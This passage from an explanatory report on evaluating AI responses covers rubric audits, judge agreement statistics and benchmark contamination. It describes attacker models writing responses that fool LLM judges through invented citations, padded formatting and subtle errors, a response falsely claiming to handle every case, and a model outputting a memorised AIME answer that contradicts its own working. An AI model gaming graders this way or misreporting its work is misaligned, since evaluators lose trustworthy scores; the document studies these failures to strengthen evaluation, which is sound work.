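Because these checks assess one criterion at a time, they miss conflicts between criteria. One rubric that PReMISE generated passed 4.0 of the five checks on average. Yet no response can meet two of its criteria together when the user's premise is false, because one requires the response to accept the premise without challenging it and the other requires it to refute false claims in the first sentence.

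### Checks on the whole rubric

An auditor also reads the criteria together, starting with what they leave out. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. A model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, passing a response that assumed a 3% rate and failing one that asked for the rate. The human-written rubric required the response to notice that the rate was missing.

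To find missing criteria, an auditor can list everything the instructions require, including what they only imply. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents should avoid jargon even if the user doesn't say so. The auditor can also try to write a poor answer that meets every criterion. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that checks only whether the response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

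Duplicates are harder to spot when they are not simple rewordings. Dhole and Agichtein print the physicians' rubric for a HealthBench question from a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. Four of its nine positive criteria, worth 37 of the 75 positive points, concern getting help or reaching a better-equipped facility, and a negative criterion deducts 10 points for failing to advise the woman to call for help and prepare for transfer. The physicians may have wanted this emphasis, since a transfer could save her life, but an auditor should ask them. Two criteria also seem to contradict each other, since one awards 7 points for saying that light pressure may help in prolonged labour and the other deducts 10 for advising light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

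Weights can also have the wrong sign. For the same question, a language model produced a rubric with five positive criteria worth 17 points in total and five negative criteria worth minus 17. But the negative criteria describe good behaviour, such as "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment". A response that did everything right would meet all ten criteria and score zero, while one that met the positive criteria and committed all five faults would score 100%. The prompt that Dhole and Agichtein gave the model may have contributed, because it described negative criteria as "things a response MUST AVOID". It is safer for every criterion to describe the behaviour that earns or loses the points.

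Even with sensible weights, a response can make up for a serious failure by meeting minor criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues give critical criteria 5 points, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. If a rubric has one critical criterion and five minor ones, a response that fails only the critical one still scores 50%. An evaluator who finds that unacceptable can cap the score of any response that fails a critical criterion.

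A rubric may also reward a particular method when only the result matters. Zhang and colleagues describe a request for Java code that converts every possible SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB, which is not feasible. A model-written rubric required specific software libraries and a design pattern that the user had not mentioned. It favoured a response that falsely claimed to handle every case over one that stated the limits and proposed a workable subset. The hidden test that required a function named `get_annotation` had the same fault of rewarding a particular method. Criteria about method make sense when the method is part of the skill. Chen and colleagues note that rubrics for intermediate steps can reveal when a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

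### Auditing rubrics by the scores they produce

A rubric can read well and still lead a judge to bad scores. Roy and colleagues therefore audit the rubric and the judge together, as one measuring instrument. They study reusable rubrics, which apply the same criteria to many prompts, and they use preference pairs, in which people have said which of two responses to a prompt is better. The audit has four axes:

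- Structural adequacy is the number of the five wording checks that the average criterion passes.
- Reliability covers whether three judge models agree, whether one model gives the same verdict when it runs five times, and whether its scores stay the same when someone paraphrases the criterion.
- Preference fit covers whether the criteria apply to the prompts and measure different things, and whether a judge that uses them picks the responses people preferred.
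- Adversarial robustness is how well the criteria resist bad responses that exploit their wording.

The audit compares six sources of rubrics on four collections of preference pairs. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ derive criteria from human preferences, while AgentEval starts from a description of the task. PReMISE's own generator prompts a model to describe how the two responses in each of 1,000 pairs differ, then merges thousands of suggestions into about 20 criteria. In the table, agreement between judges is 1 if they agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. The fool rate is the share of attacks that succeed. The last two rows show PReMISE's rubrics after two different repairs.

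| Rubric source | Wording checks passed (of 5) | Agreement between judges | Fool rate | Preferred response chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, original | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
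| PReMISE, criteria selected by preference | 3.83 | 0.499 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, criteria reworded against attacks | 4.39 | 0.519 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

No source of rubrics was best on every measure. Judges agreed well when they used Inverse CAI's rubrics, but those rubrics were also the easiest to exploit. High agreement therefore doesn't prevent exploitation, since judges can all accept the same bad response. Auto-Rubric's rubrics were the hardest to exploit, but judges agreed least when they used them. Many of Auto-Rubric's criteria apply to only one question, such as how to replace an outdated function in the text editor Neovim. In the collection where the team measured this, the average criterion applied to 3% of prompts, which gave attackers few chances to exploit it. AgentEval's four criteria (helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance) have the opposite weakness, because they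 apply to almost anything and cover little of what a particular kind of task requires.

One of PReMISE's repairs discards criteria that distinguish the two responses but don't favour the one people preferred. Length is a typical example, since many pairs differ in length but people prefer the longer response only about half the time. This repair raised the share of correct choices from 65.0% to 68.6%. The other repair rewords criteria to resist attacks, and keeps a new wording only if it lowers the fool rate without lowering reliability. It cut the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the reliability condition, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and agreement to 0.488.

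Each repair did little to fix the other problem, as the table shows. When the team applied both, the fool rate was about 38% and agreement fell to 0.468.

Repairing the rubrics led to more correct choices, but mostly by undoing the harm that the original criteria had caused. Roy and colleagues tested three judge models with two prompt formats each. In five of the six combinations, the judge scored within two percentage points of the same result whether it had no rubric or the selected criteria. Across those five, accuracy averaged 68.7% without a rubric, 68.5% with the selected criteria and 65.1% with the original ones. In the sixth, the judge without a rubric often failed to give a verdict that the software could read. A rubric can still show why a response scored badly, but this experiment gives little reason to think that these rubrics made the judges more accurate.

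### Responses that satisfy the words but not the purpose

PReMISE measures the fool rate with three models. One model, the attacker, reads a criterion and writes a response that should score highly on it while defeating its purpose. It rotates through six strategies, which include inventing studies, hiding thin content behind impressive formatting, and mixing correct statements with subtle errors. A judge scores the response from 0 to 10. If the score is at least 7, a third model, which doesn't know that score, decides whether the response really has the quality in question or only exploits the wording. The Verified Fool Rate is

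(responses that score at least 7 and exploit the wording) / (all attempts)

The attacker made 500 attempts per criterion. A rate of 46.4% is 232 successes for the average criterion, and 36.0% is 180.

A precise criterion can be easier to game than a vague one because an attacker can see what to imitate. PReMISE produced a criterion that requires a response to base its claims on evidence, which an attacker can superficially meet with invented citations. Roy and colleagues add a warning about the known trick rather than return to vague criteria. For example, they add to "Demonstrates domain expertise" that citing paper titles without discussing their content doesn't count, and neither does listing technical terms without applying them. Another repair caps the score at 2 out of 5 if the response contains any false claim.

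The fool rate depends on the third model's judgement. To check it, three people voted on each of 42 high-scoring responses. The model flagged 22 responses as exploits, and the majority agreed on 16 of those. The majority also identified three exploits that the model had not flagged. The published rates may therefore be somewhat too high for this attacker, though a more skilful attacker could find exploits that this one missed.

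### Rubrics by people and by models

Experts need a lot of time to write criteria for every task, so many developers would like models to do it. RubricBench tests how well models write criteria, using 1,147 preference pairs from existing collections that cover chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety. For each pair, two annotators independently wrote rubrics of two to ten yes-or-no criteria from the instructions, without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer merged the two versions and removed anything subjective or inessential.

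Zhang and colleagues then had judge models choose the better of two responses with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written itself, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
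| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own. The gap was widest in safety, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 25% with its own rubric and 91% with the human one, largely because models tend not to write criteria that require a refusal. Sampling more rubrics from the same model did not help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% with up to 32 of its own rubrics, but reached 75% with only two randomly chosen human criteria.

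The models' rubrics were often long, but the five generation methods recovered only 26% to 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated matched no human criterion. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria hallucinations, but some may be sensible requirements that the annotators left out.

RubricBench probably overstates how much a good rubric helps in ordinary work, because its response pairs were chosen to be difficult. In many of them the worse response is much longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges without a rubric did worse than guessing. In PReMISE's less selective collections, judges without a rubric were right about 69% of the time, and generated rubrics did not improve their accuracy. PReMISE did not test human-written rubrics, so it does not show how much those would help on ordinary pairs.

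Judges also misapplied good rubrics, which helps explain why they reached only about 85% even with human-written criteria. In one case, a judge noted that a response lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. Calculating the score from separate verdicts on each criterion, as HealthBench does, prevents that particular mistake.

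Dhole and Agichtein compared rubrics generated by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with those physicians wrote for HealthBench. Given only the question, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of the criteria it wrote matched none of theirs. RubricRAG, the study's proposed method, finds similar questions and gives the model the physicians' rubrics for them as examples. With 20 examples, both figures fell to about 41%.

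The new rubrics also produced scores closer to those from physicians' rubrics. On 300 questions, the rank correlation between scores from generated and physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 would mean the same order. The average score was 36.6% under the physicians' rubrics but −3.5% under the original generated rubrics. Criteria with the wrong sign may explain much of that difference. RubricRAG brought the average to 40.8%.

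However, RubricRAG's criteria were more repetitive, with the share of overlapping pairs rising from 12.6% to 17.0%. For the woman in labour, it gave 10 points for advising emergency help and transfer, gave another 10 for saying that complications require rapid escalation to advanced care, and deducted 10 for failing to stress transfer. Dhole and Agichtein also trained a version of the model on the physicians' rubrics. Its wording matched the physicians' much more closely than the untrained model's did, but its scores followed theirs less closely than RubricRAG's did.

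### Improving generated rubrics

Other researchers accept that models write poor first drafts of rubrics and try to repair them automatically. Yang and colleagues' system, RubricArmor, works much like PReMISE's attacks but targets a whole rubric for one question. An attacker writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. A separate model confirms that the defect is real and substantially lowers the response's quality. A repair model then revises the rubric, and the system keeps the revision only if the bad response no longer gets full marks and a reviewing model approves. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

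Across nine sets of preference pairs, unrevised model-written rubrics identified the better response 70.1% of the time on average. RubricArmor raised this to 77.1%, while the best competing method reached 74.0%. On one group of tests, the rubrics averaged 4.7 criteria, up from 4.4, so most of the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

Having the attacker write an actual bad response was important. Average accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that met the rubric but had no deliberate defect. A vague concern about a rubric gives the repair model little information and can lead to criteria that penalise good answers.

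The gains varied with the model that wrote the rubrics. On JudgeBench, one of the three benchmarks, RubricArmor raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. Yang and colleagues did not compare the repaired rubrics with expert ones, and they warn that errors by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric.

Rubricon does compare its results with expert rubrics. It starts with five drafts and uses example responses from a strong and a weak model to choose between them. For each criterion, Tkachenko and colleagues calculate

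edge = pass rate of the strong model's responses − pass rate of the weak model's responses

This resembles how auditors find wrong answer keys, since a criterion that weak models meet more often than strong ones is suspect. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge, then adds useful criteria from the other drafts and covers any prompt requirements still missing. It looks for gaps by generating bad responses and responses meant to be excellent. Finally, it removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that an evasive or weak response could satisfy.

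To test Rubricon's rubrics, the team ranked eight models' responses to each task with Rubricon's rubric and again with the expert one. Over four benchmarks in finance, law, health and other fields, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.359 for a single draft, 0.408 after one round of additions and removals, and 0.428 after two. The best competing method reached 0.393, but even 0.428 is only moderate agreement with the experts. The largest single improvement came from generating bad responses, which raised the correlation from 0.362 to 0.388 and supports RubricArmor's approach.

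On RubricBench's pairs, Rubricon identified the better response 59.8% of the time, half a percentage point more than the next-best method, a difference well within the margin of error. That figure counts only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10, so it isn't exactly comparable with RubricBench's own results. Rubricon may also delete a criterion that the evaluation needs, because a criterion that penalises a fault found in strong models but not in weak ones will have a negative edge.

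Training on rubrics from either system also improved models. RubricArmor led in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. A model trained on health questions with Rubricon's rubrics scored 4.5% higher under physicians' criteria than one trained with rubrics from the best competing method.

Tkachenko and colleagues nevertheless recommend that experts always review generated rubrics. Rubrics written by experts need review too. The team excluded the chemistry tasks of ProfBench, a benchmark of professional knowledge, because their criteria were sometimes vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. In Dhole and Agichtein's sample from HealthBench, the physicians' own responses scored only 36.6% on average under the physicians' rubrics. This result is harder to explain. The responses may have been incomplete, the criteria too demanding or the small grading model inaccurate, or physicians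 may disagree about what a good answer contains.

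## Agreement among human and AI graders

Physicians disagree about what a good health answer contains, and so do other experts who apply the same criterion to the same response. Evaluators usually measure this disagreement with raw agreement, Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, and the choice of measure can make the same verdicts look much more or less consistent.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

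Raw agreement is the share of responses on which two graders reach the same verdict. Suppose that two graders each mark the same 100 responses as pass or fail:

| | Grader B passes | Grader B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grader A passes | 68 | 12 |
| Grader A fails | 12 | 8 |

The two graders both passed 68 responses, both failed 8 and split on 24, so their raw agreement is 76%. But they agreed on only 8 of the 32 responses that at least one of them failed.

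Much of the agreement arises because both graders pass most responses. Each passes 80 of the 100. If they handed out verdicts at random in those proportions, they would both pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the responses and both fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) uses to compare graders of audio models, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

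Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

The version of kappa that Bean and colleagues used in their review of 445 benchmarks assumes that random verdicts would be spread evenly across the possible answers. It would give 0.52 here, so readers need to know which version a paper reports. Cohen's kappa would also be 0.52 if the graders had agreed on 38 passes and 38 fails and disagreed on 24 responses.

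Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the formula

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. To find D_e in the example, pool all 200 verdicts, 160 passes and 40 fails. Two verdicts drawn at random from the pool differ about 32% of the time, so α is 1 − 0.24/0.32, or about 0.25 again.

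Alpha is more flexible than kappa. *Rating Roulette* (2025) points out that alpha works with any number of graders, tolerates missing ratings and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. On a five-point scale, evaluators often square the differences, so a split between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5.

The two statistics also respond differently when one grader is stricter. If grader A had passed all 24 of the disputed responses and grader B had failed them all, raw agreement would still be 76% and alpha about 0.25, but kappa would rise to 0.31. This is because kappa is calculated with a lower level of chance agreement when graders' pass rates differ, so the same raw agreement produces a higher kappa. An auditor should therefore check which grader passed each disputed response, as well as the statistic.

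### When almost every response gets the same verdict

Kappa and alpha become hard to interpret when graders give almost every item the same verdict. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated 300 AI responses from English into five other languages and checked whether each of six judge models gave all six versions the same verdict. The responses answered requests for things such as financial advice, and almost none were refusals. When asked whether a response was a refusal, the judges Command-A and Gemma were each consistent 99.89% of the time, yet alpha was 0.00 for both.

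A single "yes" among 1,800 verdicts would produce both figures. It would lower raw agreement by about 0.11 percentage points, about the same as the disagreement expected by chance when one verdict in 1,800 differs. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly less consistent (98.74%) in judging whether the response explained its decision, but alpha was 0.97 there because both verdicts were common.

An alpha of zero in such a case means that the sample contained too few refusals to show whether the judge recognises them well. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting raw agreement alongside the corrected figure, and an auditor can also add examples of the rare verdict.

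Student exams show the same pattern. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents software for grading with rubrics and tests it on answers to college chemistry questions. On one criterion, the judge model matched the human grader on 27 of 29 answers (93%), but kappa was zero. Nearly every student had met the criterion, so a judge that passed everyone without reading the answers would have agreed with the human about as often.

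### Why physicians disagree about HealthBench responses

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a response met one of 34 criteria. The judgments cover 29,511 response-criterion pairs, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs. Because they marked the criterion as met about 77% of the time, chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%. The kappa between two physicians is therefore only about 0.4.

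The study divides the variance in the verdicts among three sources. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. The physician accounts for 2.4%, which means few physicians were consistently strict or lenient. The individual case accounts for the remaining 81.8%.

That 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in whether responses meet a criterion, because the statistical model had no separate term for those differences. The published figures allow a rough division. Two physicians who grade the same case differ about 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance of 0.22/2, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this estimate, disagreement makes up about 60% of the variance in the verdicts, and real differences between responses on the same criterion make up a little over 20%.

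Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to explain which cases the physicians disputed. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. Excluding the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disputed share by 0.06 percentage points. Statistical models that used the length and wording of the text did little or no better than guessing. An auditor who wants to find the disputed cases therefore has little choice but to have several people grade the cases.

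The clearest pattern concerned missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| True medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a dispute by 2.55, while true medical uncertainty made almost no difference (a factor of 1.01). A likely reason is that graders fill a gap in the question with different assumptions. Suppose a parent asks what dose of a medicine to give a child but does not mention the child's weight. One physician may pass a response that gives the usual range, while another may fail it for not asking about the weight. But when the evidence on a treatment is unsettled, physicians who know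 this can agree that a good response should say so.

The study documents the pattern but does not test this explanation. Disputes were most common on criteria about asking for more context (30.0%) and least common on criteria about expressing uncertainty (19.2%), which is consistent with the explanation. This difference may also complicate the comparison, which does not hold the criteria constant, because questions with missing context may have attracted different criteria from the others. The uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding the missing context to every question would still leave most disputes unresolved.

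Only two physicians graded the response in 94.1% of cases, so a typical dispute is a tie. Having so few graders also hides disputes, because two physicians chosen at random will agree half the time even on a case that would split physicians in general evenly. Disputes appear in 22.5% of cases, so physicians in general must hold differing views on about 45% of cases or more.

No physician graded the same case twice, so the study cannot separate differences between physicians from inconsistency within one physician. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists re-read slides they had called atypical, a borderline diagnosis, and repeated that diagnosis only 53% of the time. The software maintainers may have been similarly inconsistent, since they accepted only 68% of human patches that their own projects had merged years earlier.

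### How closely LLM judges match people

Agreement among human graders can serve as a standard for LLM judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares each judge's average kappa with the average among human graders, which was 0.801 on its question-answering data, and calls a judge human-like if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average. A judge with a kappa of 0.7 would not meet that standard, although it would exceed the roughly 0.4 that physicians reach on HealthBench. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies, but such a figure means little without the kappa among humans on the same task.

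Three benchmark projects measured agreement on individual criteria. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to check coding work that automated tests cannot fully assess, such as whether an agent removed obsolete code. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had three financial analysts and three LLM judges apply the same criteria to AI-written financial reports. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two judges apply 931 criteria to research reports by three AI systems.

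| Project | Graders compared | Verdicts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | LLM judge and people | 200 | 0.78 to 0.88 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Two LLM judges | 1,306 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Luan and colleagues | One LLM judge and one analyst | 4,052 | 0.69 on average |
| Luan and colleagues | Two analysts | 4,052 | 0.62 on average |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Two LLM judges | 2,793 | 0.53 |

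Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the high agreement between their judges to the criteria, each of which checks one thing and contains all the information a grader needs. Three experts had also reviewed the tasks, and the team removed criteria that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, graded 30 responses five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the criteria. The team does not report how well people agreed with each other, so there is no human baseline for comparison.

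Even a very accurate judge can distort the final score on SWE Atlas, because a response fails if it misses any mandatory criterion. The codebase question-answering tasks have about ten criteria each, all mandatory. If a judge misgrades 5% of criteria and its errors are independent, a response that meets all ten will pass only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the time. The same error rate would distort a score averaged across criteria far less.

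On the financial reports, the judges agreed with the analysts slightly more than the analysts agreed with each other. When Luan and colleagues compared the majority verdict of the three judges with that of the three analysts, kappa rose from 0.69 to 0.81, because a majority vote removes some individual errors. On items where both panels were unanimous, the verdicts matched 98.67% of the time, but this figure excludes the 29% of items on which at least one panel was split.

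Luan and colleagues then used the judges to select criteria without further human work. They kept a criterion only if the three judges agreed with one another about it on each of the ten reports that answered the same question, and 3,687 of 14,450 candidates (25.5%) passed. A filter this strict will discard many reasonable criteria by chance. In the comparison with analysts, the judges were unanimous on 85% of items, and at that rate the chance of ten unanimous verdicts in a row is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%.

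Selecting criteria for consistency may also change what the benchmark measures, by shifting weight away from insight, which is hard to grade but is much of what a client pays for. When one judge model applied the criteria three times, its verdicts changed on 10.0% of criteria about insight but only 6.9% of those about following instructions. Luan and colleagues call the surviving criteria "gold", but explain that they mean the criteria are reproducible and useful for comparing products, not that every criterion has been proven right.

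*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a rubric helps an AI judge. Its tasks require complete financial models in spreadsheets, which took human experts 18 hours on average to build. Without the rubric, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each spreadsheet from 0 to 100 using a short guide by someone with no financial expertise. These scores had a correlation of only 0.20 with those of human graders. With the experts' detailed rubric, the correlation rose to 0.63. The human graders' scores correlated at 0.965 with the lead expert's and 0.986 with each other's, but an analyst guided the graders and verified their scores.

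Even with the rubric, the judge's scores were too high. Correlation doesn't measure this, only whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that added 20 points to every human score would have a correlation of 1. Human graders gave GPT-5.4 an average of 70.9% on ten tasks, while the judge gave it 87.5% on all 25. The two sets of tasks differ, but Krumdick and colleagues also found that the judge overestimated scores when they compared it directly with the graders. Such a judge might be good enough to rank systems, but not to decide whether a spreadsheet is ready for a client.

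### Why agreement depends on the criterion

These projects differ in their tasks, judges and human graders as well as their criteria, so the gaps between them can't be attributed to the criteria alone. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison because three people and five LLM judges scored the same 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, using three criteria. The table shows the average correlation between two graders.

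| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's checkable requirements | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Uses acceptable language | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Contains no invented content | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On the checkable criterion, the judges' agreement with people was 88% of the agreement between two people, compared with 58% and 66% on the two criteria that Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective. Judging whether content is invented can be subjective because a grader often cannot tell from the answer alone and has to rely on background knowledge.

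Each of these correlations is between two individual graders. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared each judge with the average of the three people, the correlation on the checkable criterion would have been 0.519 instead of 0.418. The judges would then have appeared to agree with people better than people agree with each other, but only because an average is less noisy than one person's scores.

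Rao and Callison-Burch sorted their criteria by keyword. Their two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, disagreed on 21.5% of all verdicts. The rate was 27.9% for criteria that call for critical analysis, such as assessing a method's limitations, and 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or going into depth. It was highest, at 36.7%, for criteria with numerical thresholds, but that figure comes from only ten criteria, each applied to three systems, and the figure for listing comes from nine. The rates are not corrected for chance, so a low rate may only mean that most reports met the criterion.

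Critical analysis probably causes more disputes because a grader has to decide how much is enough. A report that mentions one limitation in passing has arguably assessed the method's limitations, and a lenient grader will accept it. In 75% of the disagreements, Gemini passed the report and Claude failed it, which fits this explanation. Gemini also scored all three systems higher than Claude did, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The two judges ranked the systems in the same order overall, but their rankings matched on only 15 of the 65 individual questions.

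Graders can also attach different meanings to the same word. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked their judges whether responses that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance were safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of them unsafe, on the grounds that an AI should not give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly considered them safe. Running the judges again would not resolve this, because they define "safe" differently. The evaluator has to decide which definition the criterion should use.

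A criterion may also depend on a rule that the judge isn't given. In the chemistry examination, one criterion gave credit for a full explanation of how potential energy relates to ionisation energy, and another gave credit for a partial one. On the partial criterion, the judge matched the human grader on only 5 of 32 answers (kappa −0.385), often giving credit where the human did not. The human graders may have reserved partial credit for students who had not earned full credit, but the criterion doesn't include that rule, and a judge that considers one criterion at a time could reasonably give partial credit for a full explanation. Another partial-credit criterion in the same examination had a kappa of 0.11.

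An average over a whole rubric can hide low agreement on individual criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) examined responses to users who show signs of psychosis and found an average kappa of 0.66 between three LLM judges and the human consensus. For individual criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 depending on the judge.

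HealthBench seems to be an exception, since the criterion explains so little of the physicians' disagreement. This is probably because its 34 shared criteria are similar to one another. About 70% of them call for a value judgement, which leaves few purely factual criteria to compare them with.

### When judges agree with each other but not with experts

Low agreement is more informative about grader error than high agreement. If every response has one correct verdict, at least one grader is wrong whenever two disagree. Two graders who disagree on 24% of responses must therefore have an average error rate of at least 12%. High agreement doesn't show that the error rate is low, because two graders who always agree could both be wrong every time.

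LLM judges can share errors, just as models can all dispute a correct answer key. Mukherjee and colleagues also had 14 judges choose the better of two answers to health questions in three Indian languages. The average kappa was 0.445 between two judges but 0.128 between a judge and the human raters. Adding more judges to the panel did not help much, because their average moved towards the view they shared rather than the human raters' view. The dataset has no measure of agreement between the human raters, though, so part of the gap may reflect noise in their ratings.

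An evaluator who sees judges disagree may try to clarify the rubric. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that adding representative examples and context brought human and LLM scores closer together, while making the rubric more complex tended to move them further apart. Because human scores are expensive to collect, evaluators may be tempted to check only whether the judges agree with each other.

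In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this shortcut in October 2026 on SummEval, a set of news summaries that three experts had rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The AI panel consisted of three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Han and Kim preregistered the study by fixing their hypotheses and statistical tests before the main experiment, but they recorded them in their own dated files and not with an outside registry.

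Claude Opus 5.5 first split the instructions for each quality into separate clauses. The five judges then applied every clause to a fifth of the summaries to show which clauses they disagreed on most. Finally, Claude read the disputed summaries and the judges' reasons and rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to half of the clauses for each quality. Where possible, the procedure also attached examples that all five judges had passed or failed. It never used the experts' ratings. As a control, Han and Kim made the same kind of edits to an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

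On the remaining summaries, the edits raised alpha among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646, a gain of 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Editing the randomly chosen clauses left alpha almost unchanged, at 0.572, so the judges' disagreements showed which clauses needed editing.

The judges' agreement with the experts did not improve. Kendall's τ, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the summaries, went from 0.501 to 0.494. The confidence interval for the change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a substantial improvement is unlikely. Agreement was slightly higher after the random edits (0.516) than after the targeted ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

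Han and Kim's explanation is that the editing model had no information about how the experts had understood an ambiguous clause. Suppose a clause asks whether a summary "covers the main points". Some judges require every main point, and others accept most of them. If the editing model rewrites the clause to require every point, the judges will agree more. But if the experts had accepted summaries that covered most of the points, all five judges will now apply the wrong standard.

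The procedure had no clear effect on two other datasets, so the positive result comes from one set of summaries. In one of those two datasets, HealthBench, it edited only 5 of the 34 criteria, and those 5 applied to 15% of the cases. The editing model also belongs to the same family as three of the five judges, which may have made its wording easier for them to interpret the same way.

In one small example from a preliminary check, two AI graders agreed on the wrong verdict. Under one HealthBench criterion, a response fails if it asks the user for more information. Han and Kim wrote a response that consisted only of unnecessary questions, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna marked the criterion as met. Haiku correctly noted in its explanation that the response asked questions and should fail, but then took "met" to mean that the failure had occurred. A person who read that explanation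 could have spotted the error immediately. Luna returned only a score, so it is unclear whether it made the same mistake.

Han and Kim advise evaluators to use disagreement among judges to find ambiguous clauses, then consult a small set of human ratings or the experts' original instructions before deciding what each clause should mean.

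## Leaked answers and scores earned without the skill

A grader can match the experts' verdict on every answer and still give a high score to a system that lacks the skill, because a correct answer doesn't show how the system arrived at it. The system may have seen the solution in training (contamination), or it may find the answer during the test, for example on a web page. A clue in the task or a flaw in the grader may also make the skill unnecessary. These routes need different checks, because searching the training data won't reveal an answer left in the test environment.

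### Searching the training data

A model's developer can search the training data for a benchmark's text and remove the documents that match. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model, Anthropic says it dropped any document with at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer tasks, it compared every run of 20 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) and dropped documents that overlapped with an evaluation by more than 40%.

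Even after filtering, Anthropic still found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data. On one AIME problem, Opus 4.5 had to add the numerator and denominator of a fraction, which it had wrongly worked out as 27903/32768. Those numbers add up to 60,671, but the model wrote the correct answer, 237, which it had probably memorized.

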